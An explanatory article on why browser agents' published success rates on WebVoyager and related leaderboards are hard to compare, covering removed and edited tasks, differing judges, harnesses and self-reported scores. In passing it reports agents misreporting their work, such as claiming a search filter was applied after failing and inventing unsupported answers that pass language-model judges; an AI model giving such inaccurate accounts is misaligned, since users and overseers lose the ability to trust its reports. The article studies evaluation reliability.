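# Why the success rates of browser agents on public leaderboards are hard to compare

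## What does a browser agent's success rate measure?

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by clicking, typing and reading pages. A person types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta, and the agent works through web pages until it has an answer or reaches its step limit. The agent uses a large language model, usually one that can read images as well as text. Anthropic introduced its agent, Claude Computer Use, in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. Smaller companies such as Browser Use, Skyvern and Browserable released open-source agents around the same time.

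Makers of browser agents advertise a success rate, which is the number of tasks judged successful divided by the number of tasks counted. The tasks come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Many makers have used WebVoyager, a benchmark published in January 2024 with 643 tasks on 15 live websites. On WebVoyager, Browserable reports 90.4%, Browser Use 89.1% and OpenAI 87%. Whether these scores are comparable depends on how each company turned its agent's attempts into a percentage.

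### One task, from instruction to verdict

One WebVoyager task is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe on the site Allrecipes that serves six, has more than 100 reviews and is rated at least 4.5 stars. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the benchmark and an agent of the same name. To start the agent on this task, a program opens Allrecipes in a browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels and takes a screenshot. A script draws numbered boxes around everything on the page that can be clicked or typed into. The model receives the screenshot, the text inside the boxes and the instruction. It then writes a short thought and picks one action: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google, or answer.

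The model might first choose to type "vegetarian lasagna" into the search box. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and asks the model for the next action. The model might then click on a recipe with 4.7 stars, scroll down to the number of servings and, if the recipe feeds eight, go back to the results. The run ends when the model picks "answer" and names a recipe, or after 15 steps.

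He et al. write this loop as two equations. At step *t*, the model *M* turns the context *c* (the instruction plus the observations and actions so far) into an action, *a*ₜ = *M*(*c*ₜ). The environment *E* (the browser and the website) turns that action into a new observation, *o*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ). To keep the context short, their program keeps every earlier thought and action but only the three latest observations. They attribute part of the agent's tendency to repeat its mistakes to the removal of older observations.

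The harness is everything around the model in a run: the prompts, the form in which the model receives the page, the available actions, any planning or checking steps, the step limit and the browser set-up. The trajectory is the record of one attempt, including its actions, screenshots and final answer.

A judge, which can be a person, a program or a language model, then decides whether the trajectory counts as a success. He and colleagues could write a stable list of correct answers for only 22.3% of their tasks. For example, several lasagna recipes may meet the conditions, and their ratings and review counts change over time. The study's human judges therefore looked through all the screenshots and actions and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

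He and colleagues also had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, judge the attempts using a page of instructions. There is no partial credit, so an agent that completes only one part of a two-part task fails. If the agent's answer contradicts a screenshot, GPT-4V must go by the screenshot. If the answer contains something that no screenshot shows, GPT-4V must accept the answer. Under these rules, an agent that names a lasagna for eight, with the "8" visible on the page, should get a 0 even if the recipe meets every other condition. An agent that reports six servings without ever scrolling to the line that lists them can get a 1.

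### The choices inside the formula

Write *v* for each verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *N* for the number of tasks counted. Then:

success rate = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

A browser agent's success rate depends partly on which tasks the tester includes and which model judges the attempts, and the original WebVoyager results show how much these choices can matter. The same agent solved 76.7% of the tasks on Google Search and 38.6% of those on ESPN, so dropping tasks can change its average. The GPT-4V agent's success rate was 57.1% with GPT-4V as the judge, 55.1% with Claude 3 Opus and 63.0% with GPT-4o.

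Changing the harness made a bigger difference. When He and colleagues replaced the screenshots with a text description of each page, the success rate fell from 59.1% to 40.1%. They also classified the failures in a sample of 300 tasks by cause. In 44.4% of the failures, the agent had got stuck, most often by running out of steps. With a limit higher than 15 steps, it would presumably have completed some of these tasks.

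A tester also decides how many attempts to allow at each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share solved at least once in *k* attempts. Extra attempts can only add successes, so pass@1 and pass@k scores do not belong in the same ranking. Many published scores are self-reported, meaning that the agent's maker ran the test and chose the tasks, the judge, the number of attempts and the harness.

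The success rate leaves out some things that users care about. He et al. counted a task as done whether or not the agent took a sensible route to the answer. An agent that finds the lasagna recipe in four steps for a few cents scores the same as one that needs fifteen steps and a few dollars.

### WebVoyager and its first results

The 15 websites include Amazon, Apple, Booking, GitHub, Google Flights and Wolfram Alpha, with at least 40 tasks for each. He and his colleagues rewrote some tasks from an older dataset called Mind2Web, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style, and checked by hand that the websites held the answers. They left out websites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. A WebVoyager score therefore doesn't cover tasks that require logging in, which are a large part of what an office would want an agent for.

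The agent built by He and colleagues completed 59.1% of the tasks, according to human judges. GPT-4 (All Tools), the version of ChatGPT that could browse and run code, completed 30.8%. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4V agreed with the human judges 85.3% of the time. He and colleagues recommended it as a substitute for them because their human annotators had agreed with one another about as often before discussing the cases. Several later developers used language models as judges. Many comparisons therefore use the human-judged 59.1% as a baseline for scores that were, in some cases, not judged by humans.

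Online-Mind2Web, a newer benchmark released in April 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues made it because they considered WebVoyager too narrow, too easy and too dependent on an unreliable automatic judge (*An Illusion of Progress*, 2025).

### The Steel table

The best-known success rates appear on a leaderboard run by Steel, a company that provides cloud browsers to agent developers. Steel has maintained it since February 2025, according to *Browser Agent Leaderboards, rebuilt* (Wilson and Hussien, 2026). The table below shows nine of the 22 rows that Steel listed for WebVoyager in October 2026. "Maker" in the last column marks a score published by the agent's own developers. Kura, named in one row, is a company with a competing agent.

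| Rank | System | Score | Reported | Models in the system | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | browser-control | 99.19% | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Maker |
| 2 | Alumnium | 98.5% | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 nano | Maker |
| 3 | Surfer 2 | 97.1% | October 2025 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, Holo1.5-7B | Maker |
| 7 | Browserable | 90.4% | April 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as fallbacks | Maker |
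| 8 | Browser Use | 89.1% | December 2024 | GPT-4o | Maker |
| 10 | Operator | 87% | January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Maker |
| 13 | Skyvern 2.0 | 85.85% | January 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Maker |
| 19 | WebVoyager | 59.1% | January 2024 | GPT-4V | Maker |
| 20 | Anthropic Computer Use 3.5 | 56.0% | November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kura |

The top of the table changes quickly. The March 22, 2026 version of Steel's *WebVoyager* had 19 rows, with Alumnium in first place. By October, browser-control had overtaken Alumnium, and the site's front page, Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, also lists browser-control as the current WebVoyager leader. The scores of the five agents that companies were promoting in late 2024 and early 2025 haven't changed, because each row records a test from a particular month and nobody reruns it.

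The table ranks Anthropic's 2024 agent below an academic prototype from the start of that year, but on thin evidence. The agent's 56% comes from Kura, which tried Anthropic's demonstration software on 50 tasks and counted 28 successes. An older version of the table, Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboard* (2025), listed the same product at 52%, a figure from H Company, the maker of Surfer 2. Both figures came from competitors. When OpenAI launched Operator, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* also gave 56.0% as the previous best WebVoyager score for an agent that works through screen, mouse and keyboard, next to 87.0% for OpenAI's own agent.

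The rows in the middle differ in less visible ways. Zunic's *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* reports the 89.1% for 586 tasks with slightly altered prompts, while Skyvern removed eight tasks and updated old travel dates. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) describes testing Operator in its own browser, because the model navigates by what it sees and needs a visible address bar and back button. The agent Notte, in twelfth place between Operator and Skyvern, scored 86.2% on 30 tasks, each run eight times. That score counts a task as done when Notte itself reported finishing it. When a language model judged the runs instead, Notte scored 79.0%.

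Steel publishes most of this information and warns that small gaps between scores can come from the set-up as much as from the agent's ability. It describes WebVoyager as "unusually sensitive to task drift, removed tasks, evaluator choice". Task drift occurs when live websites change and old tasks become impossible, easier or harder. Comparisons are strongest where two systems had the same tasks, the same judge, the same number of attempts and the same treatment of outdated or login-protected tasks. Steel also says that the scores are not always independently verified. Wilson and Hussien repeat the warning that rows within a single benchmark can differ in judge, harness and number of attempts.

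Yet Steel sorts the rows by score, numbers them and names a current leader, and in its FAQ it recommends using the scores to rank agents within the benchmark. That advice is hard to reconcile with the warnings, which would require a reader to open the source behind each row before using the order at all. According to LLM Reference, an index of model scores, Google gives a similar warning about its own result in the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, saying that self-reported WebVoyager results are hard to compare across companies.

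### Who controls the test on a leaderboard

Steel collects claims that others have published. To add a row, a maker needs a publicly verifiable score, a link to the paper or blog post behind it, and a homepage or code repository. Steel does not require a rerun of the agent, so the maker controls the tasks, the judge, the attempts and the harness. Such a collection takes little work to run and covers many agents, including some that outsiders can no longer test because the company has withdrawn or replaced them. Its coverage still depends on what makers choose to announce, and another such collection, LLM Stats' *WebVoyager*, lists only one model.

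The organisers of other leaderboards accept submissions and judge them. OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that built the Online-Mind2Web benchmark with colleagues at Berkeley, runs its leaderboard this way. Entrants run their own agents on the 300 tasks and send in the trajectories. They must start each task on the website named in the benchmark, because an agent that starts from Google may end up on an easier site. They must also remove the agent's own statements from the trajectories, since a false report of success can mislead WebJudge, the language-model program used to judge them. Under the rules in OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, entrants ran WebJudge themselves and the organisers then verified the results.

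Since July 2026, Online Mind2Web has also had an official partner for human review, Careerflow (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). At least two trained reviewers look at each trajectory. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* gives the price as $3,500 for all 300 tasks, which the entrant pays, and a portion goes to the Ohio State group. Entrants on this leaderboard therefore face the same tasks and the same judging procedure, which is a large improvement on a collection of claims. However, they still choose their own harness and run the agent themselves. A reviewer who receives one trajectory per task has no obvious way to tell whether it was the agent's first try or its fifth.

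A leaderboard's operators have to run the agents themselves to control those choices too. A Princeton team does this for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). For Online-Mind2Web, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 evaluations that combine 12 language models with two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use. The public table, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the harness and the model separately, so a reader can look up the same model under both harnesses. It also lists each run's cost, although the team warned in October 2026 that some of those costs are twice the true figure.

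A tester can run the agents itself and still not be neutral. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* describes how Browser Use ran Claude Fable 5 on 100 tasks from its own benchmark, inside its own harness. Such a test can compare models, but it cannot show whether Browser Use's harness is better than a competitor's.

Testing at HAL's level of control is also expensive, and the results go out of date. The HAL team ran each combination only once and has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The newest model in its Online-Mind2Web table dates from August 2025, and the table includes none of the top three systems in Steel's table.

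## Which tasks were counted?

WebVoyager has 643 tasks, but many of the companies in Steel's table counted fewer. The tasks run on live websites, and a task that had an answer in January 2024 may have none a year later. Companies therefore dropped some tasks and rewrote others before testing their agents. Working separately, they made different changes, so Browser Use's 89.1% and Skyvern's 85.85% are averages over different sets of tasks.

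### How tasks expire

Many tasks expire because they contain a date. One WebVoyager task asks for a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning from January 1 to January 4, 2024. Booking.com doesn't sell rooms for past nights, so no agent can complete that task any more. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) found fixed dates in more than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks.

Other tasks expire because a website has removed something. The developers of Aime, a browser agent for office work, found several such cases in June 2025. One task was to find which company supplies the figures in the Market Data section of BBC News, but the BBC had dropped that section in a redesign. Another was to question a particular chatbot on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it no longer existed. Newer benchmarks on live websites have the same problem. *Fara-7B* (2025) introduced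 the WebTailBench tasks and described them as valid until at least the end of November 2025, the month the paper appeared. After that, restaurants may close and shops may discontinue products.

A change to a website can also make a task's reference answer wrong while leaving the task possible. An agent that correctly reports the price of the newest iPhone will contradict a reference answer from 2024. In *#1 on WebVoyager*, Le describes a May 2026 test of four agents for which the testers had to correct the reference answers to 101 tasks.

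*WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier project, WebCanvas, in which 12% of a sample of tasks from the older Mind2Web dataset expired within a year. At that rate, about 77 of WebVoyager's tasks would have expired by January 2025. This is only a rough estimate, because the two datasets use different websites.

Someone could maintain WebVoyager centrally. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line, repaired its faulty tasks, released the result as version 2.1 and scored 19 agents on the old and new versions. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the repairs changed some conclusions about accuracy and efficiency but did not fully overturn the ranking. WebVoyager has had no similar update. Akkil and colleagues write that its creators haven't actively maintained it, and each tester has had to decide alone which tasks still work.

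### The Emergence audit

Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI published an audit of WebVoyager in March 2026. Two annotators independently reviewed all 643 tasks. The audit lists 11 shortcomings, five in how the tasks are written and six in how testers have run and reported them.

Emergence AI also makes browser agents, including Agent-E, which ranks 16th in Steel's table with 73.2%. Three of the five auditors also wrote the paper that introduced Agent-E, so they had a reason to find fault with the agents ranked above it. Readers can check some of their criticisms, because Browser Use published the list of tasks it removed and Skyvern published its edits. The audit also lists the number of tasks OpenAI removed as unknown, although OpenAI had published that number in January 2025.

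About 15% of the tasks don't need a browser agent, according to the audit. One is to find the current world record in the men's 100 metres, and another is to find the release date of *Guardians of the Galaxy Vol. 3*. A language model may be able to answer both from its training data. Such an answer can pass because GPT-4V, as a judge, must accept statements that no screenshot shows.

These easy tasks narrow the gap between agents' scores. Suppose two agents score 59.1% and 87% on all 643 tasks, and both solve the roughly 96 easy ones. On the other 547 tasks they would score about 52% and 85%, which widens the gap from 28 points to 33.

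Other tasks vary in difficulty with the time and place of the test. One asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now", so the correct answer depends on the hour. ESPN's front page may show or hide the North American ice hockey league depending on the visitor's country. Websites in the EU often put a cookie banner in front of the page. Emergence AI ran Agent-E from India, but most other testers in the audit did not say where they ran theirs.

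The tasks also don't require the agent to stay on the website where it starts. An agent that can't find a lasagna recipe through the search box on Allrecipes may find one with a search engine instead. Two agents can therefore get credit for the same task after doing quite different work.

### Moving the dates

Testers usually keep a task with an old date usable by changing the date, but they have used different rules. In an earlier test of Agent-E, testers added eight months to the original dates. Zunic writes that Browser Use changed 2023 to 2024 and 2024 to 2025. Aime's developers moved dates by one or two years. The auditors found that many other testers gave no details.

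The new date can change the difficulty, because on many travel sites the agent must click through a calendar month by month. For example, the Bali hotel stay begins on January 1, 2025 under Browser Use's rule, one month ahead for an agent tested in December 2024. In Aime's version, it begins on January 1, 2026, seven months ahead for an agent tested in June 2025. Each extra month requires another click and screenshot, and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. Six extra clicks would use up much of the 15-step limit in the original WebVoyager study.

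It is not clear how much this has affected scores. Aime's developers report a 100% success rate on Booking.com, even though many of their bookings were for dates seven or more months away. They attribute the result to the site's repetitive tasks, most of which follow one simple workflow. A distant date may make little difference to a strong agent that is allowed plenty of steps.

Date changes can also come with other edits. Aime's published results include a question about the price of a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip, which Apple introduced in late 2024, months after WebVoyager came out. Somebody had therefore changed the product in the question, but the description of Aime's test mentions only removed tasks and new dates.

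### What each tester changed

Among the early tests, Browser Use's had the largest well-documented removal of tasks. Zunic writes that the company removed 55, for example because Apple no longer showed the prices of some products or because there were no suitable recipes for chocolate chip cookies. In its code repository, Browser Use describes the removed tasks as completely outdated and says that changing their dates would not fix them. The auditors write that many of these "impossible" tasks were merely difficult, but they don't say how many.

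One of the eight tasks that Skyvern removed asked when Apple would release its Vision Pro headset, which was already on sale by the time of the test. When Skyvern updated the travel dates, it also changed the expected answers, and it reworded other tasks. One task originally asked for a five-star recipe for chocolate chip cookies, but Skyvern's version asks for at least 4.5 stars. That is a much easier task, according to Akkil and colleagues, because an agent looking for a perfect rating often has to go through several pages of search results.

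OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks before testing Operator and warned that its result might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, since other testers had removed different tasks. H Company counted 590 tasks for its agent Surfer 2. According to the appendix to *Surfer 2* (2025), it also moved all tasks that depended on Google to Bing to avoid being blocked by Google. This change may have made those tasks easier or harder.

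The table shows the changes testers and auditors have reported. Convergence was a company with an agent called Proxy, and Project Mariner is a research prototype from Google. TinyFish is the company that commissioned the May 2026 test.

| Agent | Test reported | Tasks removed | Tasks counted | Other changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kura | November 2024 | 41 | 602 | None reported | Steel |
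| Browser Use | December 2024 | 55 | 586 | Years moved forward by one | Zunic |
| Project Mariner | December 2024 | Some, number unknown | Unknown | None reported | Akkil and colleagues |
| Skyvern 2.0 | January 2025 | 8 | 635 | New dates, reworded tasks | Skyvern |
| Operator | January 2025 | 35 | 608 | None reported | OpenAI |
| Convergence | January 2025 | 3 | 640 | None reported | Akkil and colleagues |
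| Aime | June 2025 | 16 | 627 | Dates moved by one or two years | Aime |
| Surfer 2 | October 2025 | 53, by subtraction | 590 | Google tasks moved to Bing | *Surfer 2* |
| TinyFish | May 2026 | 2 | 641 | 101 reference answers corrected | Le |
| browser-control | June 2026 | 28, by subtraction | 615 | None reported for the leading entry | Steel |

Browser Use removed 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, which leaves 588, but Zunic reports a score for 586 and doesn't explain the other two. The auditors list Browser Use with 588 tasks. Other researchers have since adopted its list. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes tests on 588 WebVoyager tasks, after excluding 55 outdated ones.

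According to Steel's note, the 41 tasks Kura removed were invalid or required a login. Kura's launch announcement on its Y Combinator page gives the 87% but not the number of tasks.

Even two tests by the same developer can differ. Steel lists browser-control twice, with Claude Fable 5 at 99.19% and with Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.41%, both on 615 tasks. For Opus 4.8, Steel mentions a model-specific version of the tasks with 47 edited prompts, so some of the nine-point gap may come from the wording.

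### Scores over all 643 tasks

Nobody can say exactly what these agents would have scored on the full benchmark, but a short calculation gives the limits. Let *s* be the number of tasks the agent solved and *r* the number of tasks missing from its test. If the agent had failed every missing task, it would have solved *s* out of 643. If it had solved every one, it would have reached *s* + *r*. Its success rate over the whole benchmark must therefore lie between these two values:

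lowest = *s* / 643

highest = (*s* + *r*) / 643

Browser Use's 89.1% success rate equals 522 successes on 586 tasks, with 57 of the full 643 missing. Its rate on the full set would be 81.2% (522/643) if it failed all the missing tasks and 90.0% (579/643) if it completed them all. Skyvern had 545 successes and eight missing tasks, so its rate on the full set would be between 84.8% and 86.0%.

| Agent | Published score | Successes / tasks counted | Tasks missing | Range over 643 tasks |
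|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 522 / 586 | 57 | 81.2% to 90.0% |
| Kura | 87.0% | 524 / 602 | 41 | 81.5% to 87.9% |
| Operator | 87.0% | 529 / 608 | 35 | 82.3% to 87.7% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.85% | 545 / 635 | 8 | 84.8% to 86.0% |
| Aime | 92.34% | 579 / 627 | 16 | 90.0% to 92.5% |
| Surfer 2 | 97.1% | 573 / 590 | 53 | 89.1% to 97.4% |
| browser-control | 99.19% | 610 / 615 | 28 | 94.9% to 99.2% |

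The success counts for Aime and browser-control are published. The others are calculated from percentages and may be off by a task or two. No whole number of successes out of 635 rounds to Skyvern's score of 85.85%, but 552 out of 643 does, so the company may have divided by a different total. Its rate over the full benchmark would still fall within the range in the table.

The first four agents in the table competed for customers in late 2024 and early 2025. Their ranges all include 84.8% to 86.0%, so the published scores don't determine their order. Browser Use could have come first or last. To beat Skyvern on the full benchmark, it would have needed to solve at least 24 of its 57 missing tasks if Skyvern had failed all eight of its own missing tasks, and at least 32 if Skyvern had solved all eight.

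These ranges are bounds, not estimates. The upper end assumes that an agent would have solved every missing task, including any that no agent could solve. For example, the BBC's Market Data section no longer exists, so no agent can find it. The true figure for Browser Use is therefore probably well below 90.0%.

The calculation also ignores edited tasks. Skyvern's range is narrow because the company mostly rewrote outdated tasks instead of removing them. If a tester made a hundred tasks easier and removed none, the range would have zero width, but the score would not be comparable with other testers' scores.

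More recent scores are somewhat easier to compare. Browser-control's lowest possible rate, 94.9%, is higher than the best possible rate of any of the four early agents, so removed tasks can't explain its whole lead over them. Its lead over Surfer 2 is less certain because Surfer 2 could have reached 97.4%. Steel lists one of the lower 2026 scores, 80.6% on the 643-task benchmark, for an agent from Alibaba Cloud. That is lower than Skyvern's score from January 2025, but the comparison favors any agent whose maker dropped or simplified tasks.

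The table leaves out Browserable's 90.4% because a range can't be calculated without the number of tasks. The score comes from the company's project text, which appears in the software directory entry *Browserable* and on the Product Hunt launch page. Neither page's copy of the text includes the number of tasks.

### Should impossible tasks count?

Testers can reasonably argue for excluding tasks that no agent can complete, because counting them as failures measures nothing about the agent. Aime's developers say they removed such tasks to get valid and comparable results, and point out that Browser Use and Kura had done the same.

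When every agent faces the same shortened list, removing a task that nobody can solve doesn't change their ranking. Each agent has the same number of successes out of a smaller total, so all the scores rise in proportion. *RMSWeb* describes a test of this kind, with the same 588 tasks for every model and all the runs in the same period.

When agents from different companies are scored on the same shortened task list, the agent with the most removals can fall behind the others. Suppose Browser Use was right and all 57 of its missing tasks were impossible for every agent. Skyvern kept at least 49 of those tasks and must have failed them. All 545 of its successes would then be among the 586 tasks that Browser Use counted, which gives Skyvern at least 93.0% on that list. Operator would have at least 90.3%, also ahead of Browser Use's 89.1%.

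This result assumes that Skyvern and OpenAI used the same tasks as Browser Use, but some of their tasks differed. Skyvern's easier cookie task may have made an impossible task possible, so 93.0% is likely too high. But Browser Use's lead over Skyvern is still hard to defend, because Skyvern kept tasks that Browser Use dropped. This difference lowers Skyvern's score if those tasks were impossible, and raises Browser Use's score if they were only difficult.

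The lists also probably include some tasks that were still possible. The number of removals fell from 55 in December 2024 to 35, eight and three in the three tests of January 2025, although it should grow as websites drift further from the benchmark. The testers in May 2026 removed only two tasks, after repairing many others. Testers also disagree about individual tasks. Skyvern dropped the question about the Vision Pro's release date because it was out of date, but five months later Aime's developers kept it and counted their agent's answer as a success.

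Removing tasks can raise an agent's score even if some of them were possible. Suppose an agent solves 400 of the 643 tasks, or 62.2%, and a tester then removes 100 tasks, 20 of which the agent had solved. The agent now has 380 successes out of 543, or 70.0%. Its score has risen by 7.8 points without any change to the agent, while the published scores of Browser Use and Skyvern differ by just over three points.

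## Who decided that a task had succeeded?

Two testers who run the same agent on the same tasks can still publish different scores if they use different judges. Most WebVoyager tasks have no fixed answer, so deciding whether an agent succeeded often takes judgment. Some agent makers used people as judges, and others used a language model. Browser Use had people correct a language model's verdicts, but only the unfavorable ones.

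### Four kinds of judge

The simplest method is to let the agent judge its own work. A run usually ends with a message that the task is done, and the tester counts those messages, as Notte did for its 86.2% success rate. But an agent that misreads a page is likely to misreport the result too. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then reported success.

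A rule is a small program that checks the result of a run. It may compare the agent's answer with a stored answer, or look in a shop's database for the order the agent was supposed to place. Rules are fast and consistent, but each task needs its own, and a redesign of a live website can break it. Rules are most common on benchmarks that run their own copies of websites.

On live websites, a language model usually judges success by comparing screenshots with the task description, so the same judging instructions work for hundreds of tasks.

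Researchers generally treat human verdicts as the reference, although people disagree too. If the task is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing, one reviewer may be satisfied once the agent has run the search, while another expects it to name a preprint. Akkil and colleagues wrote success criteria for every task in their revised version of WebVoyager, and their reviewers then agreed 95.9% of the time.

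Their audit also lists the judges used for the early WebVoyager scores. In the table, Wilbur is a research agent and Runner H is an earlier agent from H Company.

| Agent | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 53% | Language model, one screenshot |
| Runner H | 67% | Language model, five screenshots |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | One person per task |
| Convergence | 82% | Language model with 15 screenshots, then a human check of every task |
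| Project Mariner | 83.5% | Three people per task, majority vote |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 85.85% | Language model |
| Operator | 87% | Unknown to the auditors |
| Browser Use | 89.1% | Language model, then a human check of tasks not marked as successes |

Skyvern's score is about two points higher than Project Mariner's, but the difference could come entirely from the judges. A language model judged Skyvern's runs, while three people judged each of Project Mariner's runs.

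### WebVoyager's judge

Hongliang He and colleagues had GPT-4V judge each run from the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, but not the list of actions. On 300 tasks, they varied the number of screenshots and measured the agreement rate, which is the share of runs on which GPT-4V and the human annotators gave the same verdict.

| Screenshots shown to GPT-4V | Success rate | Agreement rate |
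|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% |

The same runs scored more than ten points higher when the judge was given all the screenshots. Later testers have chosen their own settings for the judge. *FocusMem* (2026), for example, describes a WebVoyager judge that runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and receives the last five screenshots. Two scores from "the WebVoyager judge" may therefore come from different models that were given different numbers of screenshots.

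The choice of judge model can also change which agent ranks first. He et al. built their agent on three models and had each model judge all three versions. Claude 3 Opus gave the Claude version 61.6% and the GPT-4V version 55.1%. GPT-4V gave them 52.8% and 57.1%, which reverses the order. GPT-4o also put its own version first, though only by about a point. A company that uses one model for both its agent and its judge may gain a few points from the judge's preference for its own model.

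### WebJudge's three steps

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to assess a run in three steps. Take their task of browsing used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car site KBB and sorting them by highest price:

1. **Key points.** A language model reads only the task and lists its explicit requirements: used Mercedes-Benz cars, model years 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price.
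2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those with a score of at least 3.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

When Operator tried this task, it set the year range to 2001–2012. WebJudge's instructions require an exact match, so the run should fail even though every car from the right years is on the page. The instructions list this same mistake as an example of a failure. Xue and colleagues may therefore have written some of the instructions after looking at the runs on which they then tested the judge, which would inflate its results.

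WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer. Some agents don't give one, and Xue and colleagues found that the answers often contained invented information. However, an agent can then open the right page, misreport the price on it and still pass.

The instructions are also strict about method. If an agent types all the requirements into a search box instead of using the site's filters, WebJudge should fail it, because a keyword search doesn't guarantee that every result meets those requirements. A user who only wanted to find one suitable car might still be happy with that run.

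### Agreement with people

Xue et al. ran six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. At least two people judged every run, and another person settled disagreements. Several automatic judges then assessed the same runs, using either GPT-4o or o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. One of these judges, the older Autonomous Evaluation, looks only at the final screenshot.

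| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The averages for WebVoyager's judge cover only five agents because the sixth, SeeAct, gives no final answer to evaluate. WebJudge's averages on the same five would be 82.9% and 85.7%, so SeeAct's absence explains little of the gap between the two judges.

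WebVoyager's judge had agreed with human judgments more often in its original test, at a rate of 85.3%. The agent in that test stopped after at most 15 steps, whereas Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. Xue and colleagues found that the judge's agreement rate fell sharply as runs got longer, which they attribute to the number of images it has to process at once.

How often a judge agrees with people doesn't show whether it is too generous or too strict. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks according to people, 71.8% according to WebJudge with GPT-4o and 58.3% according to WebJudge with o4-mini. The two versions of WebJudge agreed with people about equally often, on 81.8% and 83.7% of Operator's runs, yet the success rates they gave Operator differ by 13.5 points.

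A judge can mark a failed attempt as a success, which is a false positive, or a successful attempt as a failure, which is a missed success. The published figures are enough to calculate roughly how many of each there were, because the two counts add up to the total number of disagreements with the human verdicts, and the difference between them equals the gap between the judge's score and the human one. With GPT-4o as the judge, disagreements make up 18.2% of the runs and the score is 10.5 points too high, which gives about 43 false positives and 12 missed successes in 300 runs. With o4-mini, there are about 20 false positives and 29 missed successes. The o4-mini score is closer to the human one largely because its errors nearly cancel out.

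### Why invented answers pass

Many false positives start with an unsupported claim in an agent's final answer. In one Online-Mind2Web run, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. Its answer listed cars "near Kentwood", but the first was in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and the second in Murrieta, California. In another run, it had to find the most recent job openings in medical health and safety. It never sorted the jobs by date, but described the ones it found as the most recent.

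These answers look correct to a judge because they repeat the wording of the task. To catch the first mistake, WebVoyager's judge has to find the locations in the screenshots. In the second run, the screenshots may not reveal the mistake, because a page of unsorted jobs doesn't contradict the claim that one of them is the newest. Under WebVoyager's instructions, the judge must then accept the claim. According to Xue and colleagues, invented answers are a main reason for the judge's frequent false positives and may have contributed to the high scores on WebVoyager, including Browser Use's.

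An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a judge. Lù and colleagues tested judges that read this reasoning, and one accepted the false claim about the search filter. Another task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the shopping cart, said so and stopped. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed the run and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

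### From judge errors to scores

The effect of a judge's errors on a score depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of failures that the judge marks as successes. Then:

observed rate = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share of all runs that succeeded and were judged successful, and the second is the share that failed but were judged successful. Statisticians have long used this relationship to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. For Operator's runs with GPT-4o as the judge, *p* was 61.3%, *s* about 94% and *f* about 37%, which gives the observed 71.8%.

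*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 140 WebTailBench runs and 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small browser agent from Microsoft. The team, from Microsoft Research and the cloud-browser company Browserbase, also tested its own judge, the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Model | Missed successes, WebTailBench | False positives, WebTailBench | Missed successes, Online-Mind2Web | False positives, Online-Mind2Web |
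|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 44% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 33% | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 57% | 7% | 29% | 26% |
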